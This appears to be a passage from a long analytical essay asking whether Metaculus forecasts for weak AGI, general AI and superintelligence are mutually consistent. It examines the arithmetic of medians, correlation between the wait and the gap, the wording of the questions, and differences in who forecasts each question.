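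The median on the gap question has not followed this pattern. It was 41 months in 2022, when weak AGI was forecast to be between five and six years away, and 42 months in November 2024, when weak AGI was forecast to be less than three years away. In July 2026, with weak AGI forecast to be 13 months away, it was 28 months. A forecaster who answers "about three years" whatever the start date is assuming that the gap depends on the technology itself, while forecasters on the date questions seem to assume that it depends on the current pace of progress.

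If that is right, the difference was smaller in July 2026 partly because forecasters expected weak AGI so soon. At July's ratio of 3.9, the implied gap is 2.9 times the wait for weak AGI, so it would equal the gap question's answer of 28.1 months if weak AGI were a little under ten months away. If weak AGI were closer than that, the implied gap would fall below that answer, and the forecasts would be in the expected order even if no one had changed their forecast on the gap question. If forecasters instead pushed weak AGI back to two years away, the same ratio would give an implied gap of about 70 months, close to where it was in late 2025.

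## Can the arithmetic of medians explain the difference?

The arithmetic of medians can explain the whole ten-month difference in July 2026, provided forecasters don't think a late weak AGI makes a long gap much more likely. It could only just explain the October 2025 difference, and it probably falls well short of explaining the 2022 difference.

A commenter on *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* proposed this explanation, and another participant asked whether it meant that Metaculus rewards users for getting the median right. It doesn't, because the site scores a user's whole curve. The median is the point on the curve that it displays most prominently.

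### Why medians don't add up

Write *W* for the wait until weak AGI, *D* for the gap that follows it, and *S* for the wait until superintelligence, all in months or years from the day of the forecast. In every possible future,

*S* = *W* + *D*

The average of *S* is always the average of *W* plus the average of *D*, but the median of *S* need not equal the median of *W* plus the median of *D*. A median depends on how the possible futures rank, and adding *D* to *W* can change that ranking.

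Suppose a forecaster thinks *W* is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 9 years, and thinks the same about *D*. Suppose the forecaster also thinks the two are independent, so that knowing the wait would give no information about the gap. The nine possible combinations are then equally likely, and their totals in order are 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years. The median of *S* is the fifth total, 10 years.

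The median wait for weak AGI is 2 years, so subtracting medians gives an implied gap of 8 years, but this forecaster would give a median of 2 years if asked for the gap directly. The forecaster has made no mistake. Unlike the medians, the averages add up, with 4 years for the wait, 4 for the gap and 8 for the total.

The total is large because one long delay is enough to make superintelligence late. Each of the two steps has a one in three chance of taking 9 years, and the chance that at least one does is five in nine. So a forecaster can expect each step to be short and still expect the whole process to be long.

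### How the answer depends on the link between the wait and the gap

The forecaster could hold the same beliefs about *W* and about *D* without treating them as independent. The table shows five ways of doing this.

| How the wait and the gap go together | Possible totals (years) | Median total | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer wait, longer gap (1+1, 2+2, 9+9) | 2, 4, 18 | 4 | 2 |
| No connection | nine combinations | 10 | 8 |
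| Longer wait, shorter gap (1+9, 2+2, 9+1) | 10, 4, 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 1+1, 2+9, 9+2 | 2, 11, 11 | 11 | 9 |
| 1+2, 2+1, 9+9 | 3, 3, 18 | 3 | 1 |

The median gap is 2 years in every row, and the average total is 8 years. The implied gap ranges from 1 to 9 years.

In the first row, a longer wait always comes with a longer gap (perfect positive dependence). The medians then add exactly, because the median wait and the median gap occur in the same future. If the two are linked this way, the arithmetic can't explain a mismatch between the two readings.

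### Is a late weak AGI likely to mean a long gap?

Several causes would lengthen both the wait for weak AGI and the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence. A war over Taiwan, a collapse in funding or strict regulation would slow AI research before weak AGI and could easily keep slowing it afterwards. If reaching weak AGI turns out to be harder than expected, that is also some evidence that the next stage will be hard.

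The supply of computing power is another shared cause. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* discusses a sceptical view of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. On that view, each modest gain in AI ability lets machines take over more work, such as making chips, which allows the next modest gain, so the takeoff lasts decades. A chip shortage severe enough to stretch the takeoff to decades would probably delay weak AGI too.

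Defenders of the scenario reply that smarter researchers use computing power more efficiently. About half of AI scaling since 2020 came from better algorithms, so a tenfold improvement in algorithms with the same chips would amount to a fivefold improvement overall. Sceptics answer that researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. If the defenders are right, the gap could be short whenever weak AGI arrives, and its length would depend less on the arrival date.

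Forecasting models tend to link when the first milestone arrives to how fast progress is afterwards. AI Futures (2025), the group behind the scenario, uses a single model to predict both when AI will fully automate coding and when superintelligence will arrive. Its December 2025 update predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model did, largely because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI speeds up AI research before that point. Someone who lowers that estimate will probably also expect slower progress from there to superintelligence, although the two stages need not slow down equally.

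There are also reasons to expect the opposite, that the gap will be shorter if weak AGI arrives later. If it arrives in 2040, the world will have many more chips, better robots and another decade of progress in algorithms, so a system that passes the tests could improve quickly. If it arrives next year, much of that may still have to be developed, especially the robots needed for cooking and sport.

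The tests for weak AGI could have the same effect. A single system has to pass all four, including the Atari game, and developers may see little point in training their best model to play it. The weak AGI date would then slip while progress towards superintelligence continued as before, so each month of delay would shorten the gap by a month. Forecasters who expect this kind of delay should see a negative link between *W* and *D*.

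The shared causes seem stronger over long periods, since a world where weak AGI takes thirty years is probably one where AI research has stalled. Over the next few years, the quirks of the tests could matter more. A moderate positive dependence between the wait for weak AGI and the gap from there to superintelligence is a reasonable guess overall. Perfect dependence is too strong an assumption, because the length of the wait would then determine the gap exactly.

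The median of the gap question has moved little as the expected wait for weak AGI has changed, which suggests that its forecasters see only a weak connection between the gap and the wait. But people made these forecasts at different times and learned new things about AI in between, so the pattern doesn't show how any one forecaster connects the two.

### Limits that hold whatever the connection

However the wait and the gap depend on each other, the median of *S* lies between the sum of their lower quartiles and the sum of their upper quartiles. The wait and the gap each have a one in four chance of exceeding their upper quartiles, so the chance that at least one does is no more than one in two. With probability at least one half, then, neither does, and *S* is no larger than the sum of the upper quartiles. The median of *S* therefore can't be above that sum. The same argument with the lower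 quartiles gives the lower limit.

In July 2026, the upper quartile for the date of weak AGI on Metaculus was 1 November 2029, and the upper quartile for the gap to superintelligence was 117 months. These add up to 1 August 2039. The lower quartiles, 23 September 2026 and 8.45 months, add up to early June 2027. The median date for superintelligence therefore lies between June 2027 and August 2039.

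The lower limit can be raised, because superintelligence would still be a full gap away even if weak AGI arrived immediately. The median gap of 28.1 months, counted from 26 July 2026, ends in late November 2028, so the median date for superintelligence can't be earlier than that.

Only the upper limit matters for the puzzle. If general AI comes no later than superintelligence in every future, as its easier criteria suggest, then its median date can't be later than superintelligence's. A median for general AI after August 2039 would therefore break the rules of probability. The actual median, 8 November 2030, is almost nine years earlier than that, so it doesn't prove that the forecasts are incoherent.

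The October 2025 forecasts also pass. On Metaculus the upper quartile for weak AGI was May 2031, and a couple of days later the page for Anthony's question showed an upper quartile of 135 months for the gap. Adding the two gives a limit of August 2042, and the median for general AI was earlier, June 2033.

The quartile limits are a special case of a result that goes back to a question from the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, which G. D. Makarov and Ludger Rüschendorf solved independently in 1982. Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, set out the modern version. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that the wait is at most *x*, and *H*(*y*) the probability that the gap is at most *y*. Then for any total *z* and any way of dividing it into *x* and *z* − *x*,

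*F*(*x*) + *H*(*z* − *x*) − 1 ≤ *P*(*S* ≤ *z*) ≤ *F*(*x*) + *H*(*z* − *x*)

When both are at their upper quartiles, the left-hand side is 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, which gives the upper limit on the median derived above.

Combining a higher percentile of the wait with a lower percentile of the gap gives a tighter upper limit than combining the two upper quartiles, because the gap forecast has such a long upper tail. Interpolation between the published quartiles gives the best combination as roughly the 84th percentile of the wait and the 66th percentile of the gap, which lowers the upper limit from August 2039 to about August 2037.

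Zhang and Richardson also prove that nobody can improve on the best limits without knowing something about how the two quantities depend on each other, because for each total, some form of dependence comes as close to the limit as you like. *Convolution Bounds on Quantile Aggregation* (2020) extends this kind of limit to any quantile of a sum.

But a connection between the wait and the gap that reaches the limit can be very odd. In the example with 1, 2 and 9 years, the largest median total comes from pairing the shortest wait with the shortest gap, the middle wait with the longest gap, and the longest wait with the middle gap. A theory of AI progress is unlikely to predict this pattern. So the limits are useful for catching contradictions, but they allow far more than a sensible forecaster would believe.

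### If the wait and the gap are independent

An estimate under independence is more informative. It takes three steps.

1. Divide each forecast into four equally likely parts, and let the middle of each part stand for the whole of it. These are the values at one-eighth, three-eighths, five-eighths and seven-eighths of the probability.
2. Add each of the four waits to each of the four gaps. Independence makes the sixteen totals equally likely.
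3. Put the totals in order and take the point halfway between the eighth and the ninth.

The eighth-point values have to be estimated from the quartiles. The estimate assumes that each half of a forecast follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a different width on each side of the median. If the median is *m* and the upper quartile is *b*, the five-eighths value is *m* × (*b*/*m*)^0.47 and the seven-eighths value is *m* × (*b*/*m*)^1.71. The lower half works the same way with the lower quartile. For the gap in July 2026, *b*/*m* is 117/28.1, or 4.16, so the two upper values are 55 and 320 months.

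The sums, in months from 26 July 2026, are:

| | Gap of 4 | Gap of 16 | Gap of 55 | Gap of 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wait of 0.5** | 4 | 16 | 56 | 321 |
| **Wait of 5** | 9 | 21 | 60 | 325 |
| **Wait of 22** | 26 | 38 | 77 | 342 |
| **Wait of 84** | 88 | 100 | 139 | 404 |

The eighth total is 60 and the ninth is 77, so the median is about 69 months, or April 2032. That is about 17 months after the median for general AI. If we assume independence, the forecasts are in the expected order.

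Adding the median direct answer of 28.1 months to the median date for weak AGI gives early January 2030, more than two years before the median date for superintelligence. The median wait is 13 months for weak AGI and 69 months for superintelligence, which implies a gap of about 56 months, twice the direct answer. The implied gap between weak AGI and general AI was 38 months, shorter than the implied gap to superintelligence.

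Sixteen totals make a coarse grid. Splitting the wait into twenty parts and using the whole gap curve gives 66 months, or February 2032. The choice of curve matters more. Replacing the inner values with the midpoints between neighbouring quartiles, while keeping the outer ones, gives mid-2033. This probably overstates the delay, because most of the probability between the median and upper quartile should lie nearer the median.

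### How much dependence the forecasts can bear

The same curves can show how strong a positive correlation has to be before the order reverses. Correlation is measured here on the bell-curve scale used for the interpolation, where 0 means no connection and 1 means perfect positive dependence. The results below are approximate and use the finer calculation.

| Correlation between the wait and the gap | Median date for superintelligence |
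|---|---|
| −1 | mid-2032 |
| 0 | February 2032 |
| 0.2 | September 2031 |
| 0.6 | November 2030 |
| 1 | January 2030 |

At a correlation of about 0.6, the median for superintelligence equals the median for general AI. Judging by the medians alone, a forecaster can hold all three July forecasts at once if they think the correlation is weaker than that, but not if they think it is stronger.

But the general AI date is only the earliest that superintelligence could arrive, and a forecaster might expect it at least a year later. For the medians to allow a gap that long, the correlation would have to be only about 0.1. The arithmetic can quite easily resolve the contradiction, but it can't easily allow for a long period of work between general AI and superintelligence.

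Even a correlation of −1 between the two steps moves the median only from February to the middle of 2032, because most of the futures in which one step is long already occur when the steps are independent.

### The same calculation for earlier readings

In late October 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for weak AGI was 27 September 2027 (9 April 2026 to May 2031). A couple of days later, the median forecast on Anthony's page for the time from weak AGI to superintelligence was 32.8 months (9.46 to 135). Adding the two medians gives June 2030 for superintelligence, three years before the median date for general AI, June 2033.

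The sixteen-cell grid gives a median for superintelligence 89 months after the end of October, in March 2033, three months before the median for general AI. The finer calculation gives 92 months, or the end of June 2033, which is effectively a tie. Assuming independence therefore removes the three-year contradiction but leaves no time between general AI and superintelligence. Any positive correlation puts superintelligence first again, and a correlation of −1 moves its median only to early 2034.

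For January 2024 and 2022, the calculation has to use the spread from October 2025, so the table below assumes that the quartiles were proportionally as far from the median as they were then. All four rows use the coarse grid and count months from the day of the reading.

| Reading | General AI median | Sum of the weak AGI and gap medians | Superintelligence median if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
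| August to October 2022 | 212 | 109 | about 164 |
| About January 2024 | 85 | 53 | about 79 |
| October 2025 | 92 | 56 | 89 |
| July 2026 | 51 | 41 | 69 |

Even assuming independence, the 2022 forecasts put general AI about four years after superintelligence. The arithmetic of medians could explain this only if forecasters had been much more uncertain than they were in 2025, or if the dependence had been of an unusual kind. In January 2024, when the LessWrong post appeared, the shortfall was small enough to be an artefact of the borrowed quartiles and the coarse grid. Independence could therefore have explained most of the 32 months that puzzled the post's readers.

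Arithmetic explains less of the recent convergence. Assuming independence, the finer calculation puts the median for superintelligence 36 months above the sum of the medians in October 2025 and 25 months above it in July 2026. This gap is the largest difference between the two readings that a forecaster who believed in independence could show. It shrank because the forecast for weak AGI moved closer and its uncertainty, measured in months, narrowed. But the actual difference fell from 36 months to 10, so a good part of the fall must reflect a change in what people forecast about general AI.

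### The long tail of the gap forecast

The gap forecast has a long upper tail. In July 2025, Metaculus showed a 12.1% chance of a gap of more than 600 months, which presumably includes futures where superintelligence never arrives. The bell curve fitted to the July 2026 quartiles gives such gaps only about a 7% chance, so the true 87.5th percentile is probably closer to 600 months than to 320.

This makes no difference to the median of *S*. In the grid, all four totals in the last column are far above the midpoint, and changing 320 to 600 or to 6,000 wouldn't change which totals are eighth and ninth. The median depends heavily on how much probability is in the tail, but not on how long the tail is. The futures in the tail take up the top of the ranking, so the median is higher among the rest.

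If a forecaster rules out gaps of more than fifty years, which had a probability of 12.1% in 2025, and scales up the other probabilities to sum to 100%, the median gap falls from 28 months to about 21. Under independence, the median date for superintelligence moves from February 2032 to around the end of 2030, within two months of the general AI median. The small probability of a gap of more than fifty years therefore accounts for about a year of the delay, and for nearly all the time between the general AI and superintelligence medians.

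The tail has an even larger effect on the average. In July 2025, the 12.1% of probability beyond 600 months added at least 73 months to the average gap. Even with every other part of the forecast at the bottom of its quartile range, the average is at least 97 months, more than three times the median of 29.9, and it could be far higher.

The weak AGI forecast has the same problem on a smaller scale. On the page for Anthony's question in August 2025, 2.3% of the probability came after 2200. That adds at least four years to the average wait, though the median was only about 20 months away. So although averages add exactly, nobody can use them to test these forecasts. *Metaculus and medians* finds a similar problem with another Metaculus forecast, whose mean depends on whether the calculation stops at the 95th or the 99th percentile.

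### What the full curves would add

According to Metaculus, a user can switch a question's chart to cumulative probability and read off the chance that the answer falls below any chosen value, not just the quartiles. Reading the wait and gap curves at many points would replace the interpolation and give the exact median under independence.

It would also allow a stricter test. If general AI comes no later than superintelligence, the probability that general AI has arrived by any given date must be at least as high as the probability that superintelligence has. The formula from Zhang and Richardson gives a minimum for the superintelligence probability at each date. If the general AI curve fell below that minimum anywhere, the three forecasts couldn't all be right. The quartiles allow this check at only a handful of dates, so it could miss a contradiction between those dates or in the tails.

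Even complete curves wouldn't show how the wait for weak AGI is related to the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence, because each curve describes only one of them. Metaculus would have to ask about that separately. It could use a conditional pair, in which users forecast whether superintelligence will follow within 28 months of weak AGI, first assuming that weak AGI arrives before 2028 and then assuming that it doesn't. If users gave the same probability in both cases, they would be treating the wait and the gap as roughly independent.

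### Coherent people, incoherent crowd

The calculation so far has treated the community prediction as one person's beliefs, but a crowd can be incoherent even when everyone in it is coherent. Suppose three people forecast whether superintelligence will arrive before 2030, in the 2030s, or later. The first gives 80%, 10% and 10%, the second gives 10%, 80% and 10%, and the third gives 10%, 10% and 80%. Each person's forecasts add up to 100%, but the median for every period is 10%, so the medians add up to 30%. Metaculus warns of this for its question groups, where the combined forecasts "are not constrained to sum to 100%".

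The same thing can happen with the wait and the gap. Let three people each be completely certain:

| | Wait for weak AGI | Gap | Wait for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 year | 9 years | 10 years |
| Second person | 2 years | 2 years | 4 years |
| Third person | 9 years | 1 year | 10 years |

Each forecaster's own numbers add up. But if a site combines the three curves for each question by taking the median probability at every point, the combined forecasts put all their probability on weak AGI in 2 years, a gap of 2 years, and superintelligence in 10 years. No dependence between the date of weak AGI and the length of the gap can reconcile these forecasts, because they contain no uncertainty.

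Averaging the curves instead would avoid this. The crowd would then give a one in three chance to each person's view, which is a coherent set of beliefs with medians of 2, 2 and 10 years. But this works only if each person has the same weight on every question. Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts and ranks them separately on each question, so someone who updated the weak AGI date last week and the gap two years ago counts more on the first question than on the second. The crowd's answers could therefore become inconsistent even if the three people in the table stayed perfectly consistent.

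## Does the wording of the questions explain the difference?

The wording could explain the whole difference, mostly through the requirement that a general AI assemble a model car. Forecasters who picture superintelligence as having no body could expect it years before any robot passes that test, so their general AI date would set no minimum for their answer to the gap question. This reading conflicts with the gap question's written definition, and the evidence that many forecasters adopt it is indirect. The awkward old tests for weak AGI matter less than they seem to, because a late weak AGI date shortens both estimates of the gap equally.

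### How AI has done on the weak AGI tests

Nobody seriously disputes any more that AI has passed two of the four tests. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) cites a February 2026 post by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI. Mollick counted the Winograd test as passed by GPT-3, the SAT by GPT-4 and the Turing test by GPT-4.5, all OpenAI models. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an essay about an OpenAI agent, also describes these three tests as "long since saturated".

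A minor objection is that GPT-3 passed the original Winograd challenge, while the criterion requires a "robust" version such as Winogrande, but later models are far stronger. Metaculus ended the argument about SAT exams in the training data by dropping the limit on them.

The Turing test is still in dispute. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a LessWrong post, called it the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which somebody is trying to make the AI fail. The contest can't settle the matter because it was last held in 2019, without judges. Metaculus resolved its question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) as ambiguous in March 2025. A more popular Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, had 791 forecasters and a community prediction of 60%. In December 2024 it was closed to new forecasts but still unresolved.

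The best evidence that an AI has passed a Turing test is an experiment in which participants picked GPT-4.5, instructed to act human, as the real person 73% of the time. A trader on Manifold's *AGI When?* called this strong evidence but noted that the conversations lasted only five minutes. The silver standard requires judges to mistake the human for the AI, which these participants mostly did, but judges with more preparation and time might not. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a forum discussion of the result, one commenter conceded that AI had met Turing's own five-minute standard but found the stricter Metaculus version more useful. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes a continuing disagreement over whether language models have passed at all.

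A judge could also easily identify an ordinary chatbot. One forum commenter pointed out that any mainstream model, asked how to make chemical weapons, would reply with a stiff lecture about its principles. Someone would have to build a version that passes for a person, and companies may see little reason to.

Nobody appears to have formally tried the Atari test, the only one left on Mollick's list, with a general model, but general models have become good at other games. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, and one general model finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours of play, half of what the Atari test allows. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model learned unfamiliar, game-like environments using fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

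These results don't quite settle whether a model could learn Montezuma's Revenge. In Pokémon, the player can take any amount of time to act, while in Montezuma's Revenge a jump made a moment late can fail. But a slow model isn't necessarily at a disadvantage, because the criterion measures play by its real-time equivalent and an emulator can pause between frames.

The question also requires a single system to pass every test, while Mollick lists three systems. A current model probably has all the abilities of those older ones, but someone still has to test it, or its developers have to state credibly that it would pass. The question was still open in July 2026.

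### A late official date shortens both readings

These obstacles could push the official date for weak AGI to long after very capable systems exist. Suppose a model available in July 2026 already had the abilities the four tests are meant to detect. By the July medians, superintelligence would arrive 41 months after that model and general AI 51 months after it. Measured from the official median date of September 2027, the intervals are 28 and 38 months. The delay shortens both intervals by 13 months, so the difference between them is still ten months.

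The delay affects the difference only if people answering the gap question count from another starting point. They might already regard the models of mid-2026 as weak AGI and start counting there. Their 28.1 months would then end in late November 2028, only 15 months after the official date of weak AGI. Their answer to the question as written would be 15 months, and the true difference between the readings would be 23 months, so the wording would make the disagreement look smaller than it is.

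Forecasters might instead imagine something more impressive than the four tests require. The title says "After a (weak) AGI is created", and someone who skims past "(weak)" will think of an AGI. If the system they picture arrives in July 2028, ten months after official weak AGI, their 28 months ends in November 2030, the median date for general AI. For this to explain the difference in October 2025, the system would have had to arrive three years after official weak AGI, which is probably too long a gap to attribute to skimming.

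The resolution rules also limit the delay, because they date weak AGI to the system's first public description. If a model first described in 2026 passed the tests in 2028, the question could still resolve to 2026. A long delay is therefore possible only if no existing model can pass without further work, such as training to hide that it is a machine.

### Would a system that passed be general?

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called fergusq argued that the four tests are poor indicators of AGI because all but the Turing test are narrow tasks, and a system that does well on those need not be good at anything else. A developer could train an existing language model further on SAT problems, Winogrande items and Montezuma's Revenge. The developer could even train it on similar games first, so that the 100-hour limit would hardly matter. fergusq would not be surprised if a company did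 this for the publicity.

fergusq had criticized a post, and its author replied that a single unified system has to pass all four tests, and that such a system would be general enough to do many other things. fergusq answered that the question text rules out a bundle of separate sub-systems but doesn't forbid training specifically for the tests. One neural network trained on all four tasks is not a bundle, fergusq argued, because the same weights handle all of them, and this training might even make the network worse at unrelated tasks. The author accepted the point but noted that nobody seemed to be doing this, although it already looked possible.

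fergusq has the better of the argument about the text, while the author's reply is more relevant to a forecast. The models closest to passing in 2026 are general ones that companies built for other purposes, and a model trained only for the tests would bring its developer little beyond a headline.

fergusq also regarded the tests for general AI as a list of tasks that require no ability beyond them. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the market's creator will not consider the system that resolves the general AI question to be AGI. The market had very little play money in it, so the figure is weak evidence.

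If a weak AGI can be this limited, it may do nothing to speed up AI research, and a forecaster who follows the question's text should allow for a long wait before superintelligence. The community's short median fits better with people who imagine a capable AGI when the count starts, or who expect a strong general model to be the one that meets the criteria. fergusq went further, arguing that if forecasters interpret the criteria differently, nobody can say what the combined forecast is about, and it shouldn't be used in arguments at all.

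### A robot or a mind

The general AI date includes the wait for a robot that can assemble a model car, and that wait seems to be long. In October 2025, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a median of 10 May 2029. General AI, which requires a similar conversation and three other tests, had a median of June 2033. The other tests account for the four-year gap. The two written benchmarks are unlikely to explain it, since models were already close to the threshold on one of them by early 2025, so the model car is the more likely cause.

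Without the car requirement, the October 2025 forecasts fall into the expected order. The implied date for superintelligence was June 2030, three years before the forecast date for general AI but 13 months after the one for the long Turing test. Someone who thinks of superintelligence as purely cognitive could have forecast both the short gap and the late date for general AI without contradiction.

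Forecasters who follow the gap question's text can't defend a short gap by pointing to the model car, because the question's definition of superintelligence covers physical skills far harder than assembling one. Slow progress in robotics would therefore delay superintelligence at least as much as it delays general AI.

The older question is about a superintelligent oracle, which needs no body. In October 2025 its median was 22.4 months after weak AGI, compared with 32.8 months for superintelligent AI in general. So forecasters who answer in months seem to allow about ten months for everything an oracle lacks, including a body. Forecasters on the date questions allowed about four years between an AI holding a long conversation and one assembling a model car.

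The contrast isn't entirely fair, because a superintelligent oracle could help to design robots, and the system that passes a long Turing test may be much less capable than the oracle. But under the written definitions, general AI has to come before superintelligence, whoever designs the robot. Ten extra months isn't enough time to develop the robot that the date forecasters had in mind.

Robots may also be a smaller obstacle than they were. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reports that Anthropic tested whether its models could get a four-legged robot to do a set of tasks. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do any of them alone, and people working with it needed 181 minutes for the whole set. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 completed all but one by itself in under ten minutes. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and directing a four-legged robot is a long way from fitting together small car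 parts, but the improvement took only nine months.

News of this kind would bring the general AI date forward and barely affect a forecaster who had never taken the robot into account. The general AI median did become 27 months earlier between June and July 2026. This is only suggestive, because Clark's newsletter came out on 27 July, the day after the July reading, and nothing shows that forecasters were reacting to robotics.

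### Can the gap question resolve cleanly?

In 2025 Vasco Grilo, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, offered a $10,000 bet to people who expect superintelligence soon, with the outcome depending on the gap question. Grilo would pay if the question resolved unambiguously by the end of 2028, and the other side would pay in January 2029 if it had not resolved by then. Both payments would rise with inflation. Grilo chose this question because its definition of superintelligence comes close to full automation.

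The terms suited someone whose median date for superintelligence was no later than the end of 2028. Metaculus forecasts implied a later date. In February 2025 the median for weak AGI was October 2026. The gap question stood at 42 months in November 2024 and 30 months in July 2025, and adding those gaps gives a date between April 2029 and April 2030, so anyone who trusted Metaculus would have declined. Another participant objected that many people with short timelines expect superintelligence to go badly, so money paid out afterwards is worth little to them. Grilo was willing to agree on a later date, but suspected that people were refusing mainly because they didn't really believe in short timelines.

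In 2026 fergusq, who at first thought the bet was about the AGI question, warned that the question might resolve because of a system that isn't an AGI, or be too ambiguous to ever resolve. Grilo replied that the bet used the question on superintelligent AI, whose definition requires very high intelligence and generality. fergusq admitted the mix-up but thought this question was also somewhat ill-defined, because it refers to the other question's "weak AGI", and wouldn't bet large sums on it.

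Grilo answered that the bet depended only on the date of superintelligence. But its terms required the Metaculus question to resolve unambiguously, and fergusq pointed out that a question about a duration can't resolve that way if nobody can agree when the duration began. The question might still have no answer even if superintelligence existed. Grilo finally replied that no money would change hands if the question resolved as ambiguous. A greater risk of that would reduce the expected value of the bet for both sides, but larger stakes could make up for it.

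That reply works if Metaculus formally declares the question ambiguous, but not if the question stays open. If superintelligence arrived in mid-2028 and people were still arguing in December about which system had been the first weak AGI, the question would be unresolved at the deadline, and the person who had correctly predicted superintelligence would owe Grilo $10,000. Such a delay is realistic, since the "silver" Turing test question closed without an immediate resolution.

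Worry about an ambiguous resolution probably doesn't explain the short median on the gap question. Metaculus doesn't score questions that resolve ambiguously, so a careful forecaster should consider only futures in which the question resolves clearly. These futures tend to have long gaps, because several years between weak AGI and superintelligence would give people time to agree on the starting date. Considering only these futures would move the forecast up toward the implied gap.

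If nobody had put a system through the weak AGI tests by the time superintelligence appeared, the superintelligence could pass them itself, and the two dates would nearly coincide. Few forecasters seem to expect this, since in July 2025 the community gave only a 1.2% chance to a gap of less than a day.

### Do forecasters answer the text or the title?

People who discuss these questions in public often get the text wrong. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* lists a two-hour Turing test among the criteria for weak AGI, but the two-hour length comes from the general AI question. The LessWrong post on the mismatch got the definition of superintelligence wrong, and fergusq, one of the closest readers of the criteria, confused two of the questions. These errors don't prove that forecasters make the same mistakes, but forecasters work from the same question pages and have little to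 gain from reading them closely.

In October 2025, the weak AGI page showed five "key factors" that users had listed as likely to affect the date. They were a war over Taiwan, reliable AI agents, delays to power and chip supplies, contracts for computing power, and a joke about an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna, which had the second most votes. None was about Atari, Turing tests or a unified system. Only a small minority of users add factors, though, and a general slowdown in AI would delay weak AGI under any definition.

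Forecasts for the Atari game suggest something similar. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) asks when an AI will learn the game in under 30 minutes, a two-hundredth of the time the weak AGI question allows. In November 2025 its median was 29 April 2026, about a year and a half before the median for weak AGI. If the two groups of forecasters agreed, the Atari test wasn't the reason for the later weak AGI date. The reason might have been the Turing test or the requirement that a single system pass every test, or forecasters might have been waiting for something more impressive than the question describes. The comparison is rough because only 62 people forecast on the Atari question.

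One forum participant thought it unclear whether people on Metaculus were forecasting the written criteria or their own idea of AGI. Another replied that users of a leading forecasting site ought to be reading the criteria, and that the early medians were hard to justify for anyone who had. Some people clearly do read them. One trader on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against weak AGI because of two of the criteria.

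The effect of forecasters ignoring the robot requirement is easier to estimate than the number who ignore it. In October 2025 the model car task probably delayed the forecast date for general AI by up to about four years, more than the three-year difference between the readings. If a quarter of that delay remained in July 2026, it would account for the ten-month difference left by then. The community prediction is roughly a median, so it would move if enough forecasters near the middle ignored the robot, even if others didn't.

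But the wording may not be the main cause. Metaculus also asks how many years after the "silver" Turing test an AGI system will arrive, and 41 forecasters gave a median of 1.33 years. This question, the oracle question and the gap question have different endpoints, but the answers to all three were under three years, while subtracting one date forecast from the other in October 2025 gave nearly six. Perhaps people give shorter answers when a question asks for a duration, whatever its exact words.

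A cleaner test would keep the question format and change only the wording. Metaculus could ask the same forecasters for the gap between weak AGI and an AI that matches the best humans at every task done on a computer. If the answer is close to the present 28 months, forecasters have been leaving out physical tasks. If it is much shorter, they have been counting physical tasks, and the wording can't explain the early date they imply for superintelligence.

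## Do different forecasters and old forecasts explain the difference?

Different forecasters could explain the whole ten-month difference in July 2026, but the public figures can't show whether they do. Old forecasts probably explain very little of it, because Metaculus gives them little weight. The gap question's median has also often been below every implied gap on record, so it can't be left over from a time when the median and the implied gap agreed.

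### Who answers each question

In July 2026, 357 people had forecast the gap and about 1,900 had forecast a date for general AI, so at least four in five of those 1,900 had never forecast the gap. The counts don't show whether all of the 357 also answered the date questions or hardly any did.

The gap question isn't obscure compared with related questions. Metaculus's questions about what the world will be like five years after AGI had between 14 and 168 forecasters each. But newspapers cite the date questions, and Metaculus counts the arrival of AGI among its most-cited forecasts, so a casual visitor is much more likely to find a date question than the gap question.

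The difference in attention is larger than the head counts suggest. Between late October 2025 and July 2026, the gap question gained 25 forecasters and two comments, while the weak AGI question gained about 100 forecasters and 117 comments.

Publicity can also change who is forecasting. In spring 2022, about 60 people joined the general AI question within a few days, increasing the number of forecasters by a fifth, and the median date moved years earlier. One forum participant suspected that an influx of worried readers from LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten caused the shift at least as much as any news about AI did.

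Recent forecasts count for more, so a small number of people have much of the influence at any moment. The *n*th-oldest forecast gets a weight proportional to *e*^√*n*. With 357 forecasts, the newest 25 carry about half the total weight. With 1,900, the newest 60 or so do. The July 2026 comparison was largely between the last 25 people to forecast on one page and the last 60 or so to forecast on another.

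Those two groups wouldn't have to disagree much. The sum of the medians put superintelligence in early January 2030. If the people answering the gap question expected general AI by then, their forecasts would consistently place it before superintelligence. The whole community gave that about a 44% chance, interpolating between its quartiles, so the group would need to be only slightly more bullish than the rest. In October 2025 the group would have had to expect general AI by June 2030, to which the community gave about a 36% chance.

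Different forecasters and old forecasts could explain even the much wider difference of 2022. The median date for general AI went from 28 June 2036 at one point in July 2022 to 30 July 2043 in September. Nothing obvious happened in AI that summer to justify a seven-year delay, so much of the change probably came from who had forecast recently.

The direction of the effect is harder to establish. People who expect a fast takeoff have a reason to look for a question about it, and they would lower the median forecast for the gap. Sceptics also have a reason to look for it, and they may account for the forecast's long upper tail.

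### How a forecast goes stale

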